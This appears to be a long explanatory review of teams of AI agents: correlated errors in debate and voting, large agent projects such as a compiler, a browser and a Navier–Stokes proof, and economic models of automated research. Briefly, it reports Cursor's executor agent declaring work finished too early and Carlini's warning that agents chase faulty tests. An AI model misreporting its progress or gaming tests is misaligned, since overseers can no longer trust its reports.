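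*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models by having three copies of each either debate or reflect separately for the same number of rounds. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the opening vote for two of the models and showed no clear gain for the third. But the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer was 3 to 7 points higher after debate than after separate reflection. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left them equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after separate reflection.

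The arguments that agents wrote often did not cause them to change their answers. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read other agents' messages and made them answer at once. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new one before writing any reasoning, compared with 22% among those that reflected alone. Agreement among three agents is therefore much weaker evidence after a debate than before it.

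### Models from different companies

Mixing models helps only as far as their errors differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on questions with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two unrelated people who were both wrong would probably also agree more than 33% of the time. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so mixed teams may become less diverse as models improve.

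Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas a simulation of independent judges reached 94%. The errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models.

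In this test the "right" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. When a sentence is ambiguous, models that give the same "wrong" answer may only have read it differently from most people. Ambiguity does not explain the whole result, though, because the nine models still counted for only 2.7 on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

Shared knowledge only partly explains why models agree. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, even though no choice was correct. On real questions without a checker, taking 25 samples from each model was not consistently better than taking one.

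Later tests also found strong correlations. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions about shares, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that the models had knowledge that the vote missed, because 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

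A different model can still be more useful than another copy of the same one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among twelve candidate answers from one strong model. Choosing by agreement across different models worked better than using the first model's own vote on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The study attributes this to less correlated errors.

### When one correct attempt is enough

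A reliable checker makes the task disjunctive, so n independent attempts again succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. A vote is more likely to choose the wrong answer as the number of attempts grows. With a checker, a set of 30 attempts has a 96% chance of success, because the right answer has to appear only once.

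*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects with models that are now old. On real software problems, where tests could check each solution, a model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. On mathematics problems, a small Llama model produced at least one right answer for 82.9% with 100 attempts and for 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same increase in attempts, the share answered correctly by the best method of choosing an answer without a checker rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

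The software result is still far below what the formula gives for equally hard problems. If every attempt had a 15.9% chance, 20 attempts would solve 97% of them. But p differs from problem to problem, so the formula has to be applied to each problem separately and the results averaged, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) does. Copies of a model succeed together on easy problems and fail together on hard ones. With a perfect checker, this correlation still reduces the value of extra attempts, but wrong answers can't outvote a right one.

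Few checkers are perfect. If one attempt in a thousand is right and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones, only about one accepted answer in eleven is right. Checking again helps little if the checker repeats its mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for this correlation between repeated checks in its method for dividing a budget between attempts and checks. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of hard problems with at least one right attempt from 60% to 69%, but a trained model choosing among the attempts picked a right answer for 38% of the problems in both cases.

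## What teams of many AI agents have built and solved

Since 2025, AI companies have used teams of up to about 10,000 agents for web research, software and mathematics. Few controlled experiments use more than a hundred agents, so most of the evidence about larger teams comes from the people who built them.

### Searching the web in parallel

Web research is easy to divide because agents can read different pages without affecting one another. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that plans the work, starts three to five subagents at once and gives each a topic. Each subagent returns only its findings. The lead agent then decides whether to start more subagents, and a final agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

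A team in which Claude Opus 4 led subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the team divided the search and succeeded.

The team also used far more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses about 3.75 times as many as a single agent. If that ratio held on the test, the team scored about half as much per token as the single agent. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they let a system use enough tokens on a problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores.

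Early versions wasted much of this effort. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" and little else, one subagent studied the car chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic had the lead agent write fuller briefs, with an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the topic. It also set rules for team size, such as one agent for a simple fact and more than ten subagents for complex research. Delays remained a problem because the lead agent had to wait for the slowest subagent in each batch.

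### Writing one program together

By early 2026, two projects had used teams of AI agents to write very large programs, although Anthropic had thought most programming was a poor fit for such teams because it has fewer parts that agents can work on at the same time.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, first tried agents of equal rank. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file, which only one agent could lock at a time. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reported that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. If Amdahl's law describes this waiting, between 30% and 47% of the work was sequential, and even an unlimited number of agents would have produced less than four times the output of one.

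Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems.

Equal agents did better in a project at Anthropic. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. An agent claimed a task by adding a lock, a text file named after the task, to the shared project. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. The agents had no orchestrator and no other way to message each other. They probably did better partly because each lock covered a single task, so an agent that held one did not keep the other 15 waiting.

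This worked while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, a single huge job. All 16 met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one. If the result failed, the bug involved the new compiler's files; otherwise, it had compiled them correctly. Different agents could then look for different bugs in parallel.

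The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines, can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on some machines, and the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. In a review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the compiler expert Chris Lattner compared it to "a competent textbook implementation".

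Cursor stopped giving its agents equal roles and, after several more attempts, settled on a hierarchy. In one attempt, a single executor agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged all the work, but it began to stop at random and declare the job finished too early. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the design that Cursor kept. A root planner divides the goal into tasks but writes no code. It can hand part of its area to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker does one task without information about the rest of the project, then sends a single written report to the planner that requested the task.

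In about a week, such a team wrote a web browser of more than a million lines. Lin told Willison that up to about 2,000 agents ran at once, although most of Cursor's runs peaked at several hundred. Two changes that loosened control made the team faster. Cursor removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. It also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because under that rule one small mistake halted the whole team and many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor accepted a low, steady error rate instead, and suggests a final clean-up before release.

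Lin reports that the system's token output rises in proportion to the number of agents. Token output measures activity, so doubling it may not double the number of working features. Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected its code to have flaws.

### How these teams keep coordination cheap

In both programming projects, each agent worked on its own copy of the code. Separate copies keep half-finished work from disturbing other agents, and conflicts arise only when agents merge their changes. Separate copies are not enough by themselves, since the pairs of agents in CooperBench also had them and often failed. But in the large projects, other agents could repair a bad merge later.

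Agents in the compiler project also left notes in files instead of sending each other messages. Unlike a message, a file uses tokens only when an agent opens it. If 16 agents each sent every other agent one update, they would send 240 messages, but 16 files could hold the same information. Using files saves tokens only if the work is divided so that most agents don't need to read most of the files.

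Automatic tests reduce the effort of checking, because agents don't need to review one another's work or agree on whether it is right. Each of Carlini's agents could save time by running a random 1% or 10% of the tests, and different agents ran different samples. But agents work towards passing the tests, and Carlini warned that they will solve the wrong problem if a test is faulty.

In mathematics, a proof checker can do the same job for proofs too long for anyone to read in full. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that a day later independent mathematicians confirmed the steps using several checkers.

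An agent that works for days fills its context window with old material and may lose track of its goal. A new agent with a short brief avoids this by starting with only what it needs, but it must first find out how the project stands. The compiler agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 14 read for each one written, though the tokens read include material they reread at every step.

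When no automatic test exists, checking can become the slowest part of the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave teams of ordinary coding agents a research field, papers and tools, and told them to keep making progress. A fresh agent reviewed every result. Within weeks the teams had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

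### From prompting to training

Most of these methods depend on instructions that people wrote and revised by trial and error. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, argued that this would not last. The group expected teams of agents to become common because they can spend more tokens usefully, finish sooner and keep unrelated material apart. An agent that does five subtasks of 10,000 tokens each in sequence starts the last one with 40,000 tokens of earlier work in its context window, while five separate agents would each start without any.

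Agents that share files or code must also avoid interfering with one another's work, and nobody can write rules in advance for every situation. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to let models learn by trial and error how many agents to start and how to divide a task. Training had already made older prompting tricks, such as telling a model to think step by step, largely unnecessary. Epoch AI thought cost would limit the use of teams where customers care most about price, and acknowledged that nobody knows what share of tasks divides well.

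Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model trained partly in this way. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. The reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ · (subagents started) + λ₂ · (share of subtasks finished) + quality of the result

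Moonshot included the first part because an orchestrator tends to do everything itself. On its own, that part would reward starting subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewarded subtasks that subagents completed. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that eventually only the quality of the result was rewarded.

The orchestrator also had a limited number of steps. Each round of parallel work used one step for the orchestrator plus as many as its slowest subagent took. If three subagents took 10, 12 and 30 steps, the round used 31. Adding a fourth subagent for an unrelated five-step task would leave the total at 31, but splitting the longest job between two subagents, at 15 steps each, would reduce it to 16.

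| Score | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (obscure facts) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (broad searches) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The team was also 3 to 4.5 times as fast on WideSearch. But a single agent that cleared old material from its context window scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, so most of the gain on that benchmark was possible without a team. Moonshot designed its own test to favour work that divides well. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of having subagents.

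Epoch AI's forecast has only partly come true. Moonshot trained the orchestrator but kept the subagents fixed, because when a team fails it is hard to tell which agent to correct. So the subagents did not learn to work with one another. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey from May, found no other company in its collection that had disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Elsewhere people still set team sizes by hand. One prompt that OpenAI released after a successful proof called for as many as 64 parallel agents, according to Scientific American.

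Moonshot has since raised its limit from 100 subagents to 300, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm*. But more agents at once do not guarantee more speed. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but saved no more time.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest team so far worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians had long asked whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

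According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set groups of agents to work on several famous problems, and agents could send messages only within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.

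Ideas also passed between groups, but only in condensed form. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts. The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof had received such prompts. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

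Work on the problem produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If the 10,000 agents did all of this work, each sent an average of about three messages an hour. To read every message, an agent would have had to read more than eight a second for 88 hours, so agents almost certainly read only a small share. OpenAI has not explained how the system decided which agents received which messages.

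Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars, while OpenAI's own computing might have cost close to one million.

This run does not show whether the number of agents or the quality of the model mattered more. The model was far more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a better-trained version during the run. The number of agents and their prompts also changed. A much smaller team, using an unreleased version of Claude, had already produced a major result in August. Anthropic reports that it raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proved to lie on a particular line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that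 this took about 60 subagents and 31 million tokens, roughly a four-thousandth of the tokens used for Navier–Stokes. But the problems differ, so the comparison does not show how many agents either one needed.

### What the makers compared

| Project | Agents | Reported comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's web research | Usually 3 to 5 subagents at once | One agent, probably with fewer tokens |
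| C compiler | 16 | Earlier models |
| Cursor's browser | Up to about 2,000 | Other ways of organising the team |
| Kimi K2.5 | Up to 100 subagents | One agent |
| Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 | None |

None of these accounts gives results for different team sizes doing the same job with the same model. They also describe projects that succeeded, and companies have less reason to publish failures. The compiler project offers better evidence about the effect of the model than about the effect of the number of agents. Carlini had given earlier versions of Claude the same task. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, while Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

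Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which parallel Claude agents shared findings while studying how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people would work in an ordinary week, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

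The physics project in which agents shared a message board is a rare exception, because Zhang and colleagues also ran isolated agents on the same problem. On a second starting point, three of six isolated agents found nothing that passed the tests, and the best of the others enlarged the energy gap 11.5 times. The strongest team enlarged it 16.3 times, a much narrower lead than on the first starting point. Zhang and colleagues also say the team searched more broadly, because its 18 agents tried 38 strategies in the first two hours while two isolated agents tried six between them. But the team tried only about two strategies per agent, compared with three per isolated agent, so the larger number of agents could explain the broader search without the message board.

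## Whether more researchers, human or artificial, bring faster discovery

In the physics project, the larger team tried more strategies in total but fewer per agent. Economists have an equation for how discovery in a whole field or country grows with the number of researchers. Forecasters now apply it to AI systems that do research.

### The research equation

Some growth theories of the early 1990s implied that an economy with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast. Charles Jones (1995) argued that this does not fit the history of industrialised countries. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown about fivefold since 1950 without a matching rise in economic growth. Jones proposed a more general equation:

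new ideas per year = c · N^λ · A^φ

Here N is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of ideas and c is a constant. The power φ is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made. The power λ, the research exponent, determines how much faster discovery goes at a given moment when more people work on it. Kremer's simplest model of population growth set λ at 1, so that twice as many people discover twice as much.

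The usual reason for expecting λ to be below 1 is that researchers duplicate one another's work. Firms in a patent race run similar programmes at the same time, and only the first to finish adds anything new. Suppose a field has 100 promising experiments and each researcher picks one at random without telling the others. On average, ten researchers will try between nine and ten different experiments, and a hundred will try 63. A thousand will almost certainly try all 100, each about ten times on average. Talking to one another would reduce the overlap, but it would also take time.

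| Rate of discovery, compared with before | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many researchers | 10 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 times as many | 100 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 times as many | 10,000 | 100 | 16 |

At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries ten times as fast, so each researcher makes a tenth as many as before. In this equation, the rate of discovery keeps rising as researchers are added, for any positive λ, whereas in the time-budget model a team's output peaks at some size.

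### Why the exponent is hard to measure

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of the stock of ideas, c · N^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ. The larger β is, the harder growth is to sustain as ideas accumulate. Growth per researcher can therefore fall because researchers get in one another's way or because ideas become harder to find.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured the fall in research productivity. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of their data, sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. How much harder improvements became to find depends on λ, because research effort grows with the number of researchers raised to the power λ. Improvements became 18 times as hard to find if λ is 1, 4.2 times if it is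 0.5, and 2.4 times if it is 0.3, and the data on chips and researchers are consistent with all three values.

If growth is steady, longer records do not help to estimate λ and β separately. For growth to stay constant, A^β must rise as fast as N^λ, so the stock of ideas grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. The two growth rates therefore determine only the ratio of λ to β.

The difference matters if the number of researchers suddenly jumps. Suppose the number has grown by 4% a year and technology by 1%, so λ/β is one quarter. That ratio fits both λ = 1 with β = 4 and λ = 0.3 with β = 1.2. If the number of researchers now rises a hundredfold and stays there, technology doubles in less than four years under the first pair of values and in about 27 years under the second. Automating research could produce such a jump, and past growth is a poor guide to the speed of discovery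 afterwards.

### Large and small teams in science

The research equation counts researchers but ignores how they are grouped. Wu, Wang and Evans addressed the grouping in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored each work by how later works cited it:

disruption = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

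In this formula, a is the number of later works that cite the original work but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the sources. If the three numbers are 50, 20 and 30, the score is 0.3. A score near 1 means that later authors treated the work as a new starting point, and a negative score means that they treated it as an addition to earlier work. Larger teams produced work with lower scores, even when the same person worked in teams of different sizes.

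Important discoveries can have low scores. One of the study's examples of a low-scoring paper describes an experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted 70 years earlier. The team's leader shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

The score also depends on citation habits. As reference lists get longer, later authors become more likely to cite a paper together with its sources, which lowers the paper's score even if it is no less original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli allowed for this and found that team size made very little difference. Above about eight authors, larger teams scored slightly higher. The evidence that small teams are more original is therefore weaker than it first appeared. It also does not estimate λ, because it concerns the kinds of discoveries teams make, not how many discoveries a given number of researchers make.

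Teams may also grow because science gets harder. Benjamin Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argued that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so people specialise more narrowly and then need collaborators. AI could make teams larger or smaller. In Fourie's model in *AI and the Research Team*, AI makes research tasks cheaper, which enlarges laboratories, but it also takes over tasks that members used to do. Team size therefore has at most one peak as AI improves. In a field where AI could do all the work, the peak typically comes when AI already does nearly all of it.

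### Faster thinking or more copies

A developer can use extra computing power to run more copies of an AI researcher or, within limits, to make each copy faster. If everyone in a laboratory thought, wrote and ran experiments ten times as fast, the laboratory would make ten years' discoveries in one year, whatever the value of λ. Ten times as many researchers would multiply the rate of discovery by only 10^λ, which is about 3.2 at λ = 0.5 and about 2 at λ = 0.3.

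If N researchers work s times as fast as a human, their rate of discovery is proportional to s · N^λ. Suppose the same computers can run either 1,000 researchers at human speed or 100 at ten times human speed. At λ = 0.5, the first group makes discoveries about 32 times as fast as one researcher at human speed, and the second 100 times as fast.

A fast researcher can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas researchers who start together begin with the same knowledge. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes a similar point about computing power for experiments. A longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger computer cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

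Faster thinking loses much of this advantage if experiments do not speed up too. If a laboratory spends half its time waiting for results, thinking ten times as fast makes it only 1.8 times as fast overall. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers would speed it up more, provided they had ten times as much equipment.

The comparison also gives a reason to doubt very low values of λ. At λ = 0.4, a thousand average researchers at an AI company would make discoveries only as fast as one average researcher working at 16 times normal speed. At λ = 0.2, one researcher at four times normal speed would match them. Few people would trade a thousand researchers for one such researcher. But λ may vary with group size. Going from one researcher to ten may bring almost ten times as many discoveries, even if going from a thousand to ten thousand brings only twice as many.

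### When software does the research

Eth and Davidson (2025) wrote *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider what happens once AI can do all the research on AI software. Better software lets the same computers do more research, which improves the software again.

Let A in the research equation now stand for the quality of the software, and suppose that software twice as good runs twice as many researchers on the same computers. N is then proportional to A, and the growth rate c · N^λ / A^β becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth in this loop therefore keeps accelerating if λ/β is above 1. This ratio can be estimated from past data, and it is above 1 if software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

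This is why such forecasts can predict an explosion, though not its timing, without a precise value for λ. They also depend on λ staying constant as the number of researchers grows far beyond anything on record. Eth and Davidson did consider other obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments and the time needed to train new systems.

Another obstacle is work that AI cannot yet do. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI can do a share α of research tasks, and L people do the rest. With unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

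L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily progress on one task makes up for slow progress on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times what the people could do alone. If σ is close to 0, so that every task is indispensable, the limit falls to 10 times, the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. Adding agents brings capacity closer to this limit, but only automating more tasks raises it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that bottlenecks did not prevent explosive growth if automation advanced fast enough. With software research fully automated and 5% of research automated in other sectors, their simulation produced it within six years.

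### A ceiling on useful effort

Even with every task automated, it might be impossible to use all the available researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test possible improvements, usually in several rounds.

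The research equation has no such limit, since a large enough N makes growth as fast as one likes. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which is whatever allows people or agents to divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful effort is the smaller of the research effort available and the effort that this technology can put to use.

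What happens after automation then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. The ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort. The usual result holds, and growth explodes if λ/β is above 1.
2. The ceiling rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier. Growth still explodes, but later.
3. The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

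If N^λ in the research equation cannot exceed a ceiling proportional to A^μ, and that ceiling already limits progress, then growth is proportional to A^(μ − β). The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, values for which the usual model predicts an explosion.

| Rise in the ceiling | Growth rate once software is 1,024 times as good |
|---|---|
| μ = 0.6, as fast as research effort | 4 times the starting rate |
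| μ = 0.5 | 2 times the starting rate |
| μ = 0.4 | The same as at the start |

All three rows have the same λ and β, so estimates based on past growth cannot distinguish them. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with research effort, which would explain why economists could leave it out. If so, the historical record contains little evidence about what happens when it falls behind.

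AI research has at least two bottlenecks of this kind. The first is that each experiment is a series of steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. More computers allow more experiments at once, but shortening a single experiment requires an advance such as faster chips. A company couldn't skip the steps by trying every possible model, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were only a 0 or a 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) models to try.

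The second bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers have to divide promising directions among themselves without duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Agents that can share what they know more directly than through written messages might coordinate more easily, but the steps in each experiment would still have to happen in sequence.

Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with the same training and information as the others, whereas a person needs years of education and then an introduction to the project. Copies can also share code and records of experiments that every other copy can use immediately. Automation could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal at the start, but only once, and a fast-growing population of agents could reach the new ceiling too.

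Copies of an AI model repeat one another's mistakes because they start with the same training. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers might eventually make a team of agents more varied than any human team, because a neural network is easier to alter than a brain. AI could also speed up research without an increase in the number of copies, if each copy becomes better at choosing what to study.

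### What the AI Futures Project assumes

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a company that at one point has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times as fast as a person. Progress on the company's software is only about four times as fast as it would be without them, because programming is just one part of the research and further programmers add less and less.

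The group's later forecasting model gives an important role to research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them. Better taste raises the value of each experiment, so it can speed up progress even with the same number of agents and amount of computing power.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this ability on eight problems in AI research. The model under test decided what experiments to run, and a separate agent always wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one processor, which ran one experiment at a time. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

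If that trend continues and applies to real AI research, the chance that improvements in taste alone would produce runaway growth in the AI Futures Project's model rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. However, the problems were chosen for quick feedback, and the quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. A forecast based on improving taste is less exposed to Trammell's second bottleneck than one based on adding researchers, but it still depends on how long experiments take.

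### Whether parallel agents add speed or ability

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that more agents solve many problems faster but do much less to solve harder ones. On hard problems, he argues, the gains shrink quickly as a team grows and may stop. Naam compares experimental results with the assumptions behind forecasts of an intelligence explosion, first for up to 100 agents and then for up to a billion. At a billion agents, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than those the experiments imply.

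Whether the distinction between speed and ability holds depends on how likely one agent is to succeed. If a single attempt solves a problem one time in a thousand, a thousand independent attempts with a reliable checker will solve it more often than not, so a group can solve problems that one agent almost never could. If the problem requires an idea that no copy of the agent would have, even a billion separate attempts will fail. The agents could still succeed by building on one another's partial results, as those in the physics project did.

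Extending a curve from 100 agents to a billion is also risky. The benefit of a larger team depends heavily on the task and on how the agents are organised, and the experiments tested only some of each. Naam acknowledges that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change the conclusion. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem may be a counterexample, but nobody has reported how a smaller group of the same agents would have done.

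The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, replied that the argument may not matter much while the models keep improving so steadily. Naam thinks better models also face diminishing returns. An earlier essay tentatively estimated that the feedback from better AI software to faster AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

### Acceleration inside OpenAI and Anthropic

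Naam cites figures from OpenAI, whose researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. Treating tokens as researchers and experiments as discoveries would give a research exponent of about 0.1, meaning that each doubling of tokens adds 7% to the number of experiments.

Neither substitution is safe. Experiments need their own computing power, which more tokens do not supply. A researcher may also use agents to plan one good experiment instead of five poor ones, or to write code and analyse results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents took on more complex tasks over the year and succeeded at them more often, so the average token may have been used for different work by the end of the year. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of activity suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks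 and people still decide which results to pursue.

Results from Anthropic suggest a larger effect. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They measured progress by a combined score from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

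Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The lower estimate could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the view that diminishing returns have already stopped the feedback, but outsiders cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic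 in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In the research equation, the acceleration compounds only if λ stays above β and progress reaches no ceiling. A single doubling of speed does not show that either condition holds.

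It is also unclear how much the number of agents contributed. If Anthropic's progress doubled only because it had more researchers, human or artificial, it would have needed four times as many at λ = 0.5 and ten times as many at λ = 0.3. But its agents also became more capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two effects by writing effective AI labour as C^γ · K, where C is the agents' ability and K is their number. If γ is 2, doubling ability has the same effect as quadrupling the number of agents. Nobody has measured γ well, and C and K rose together at both companies.

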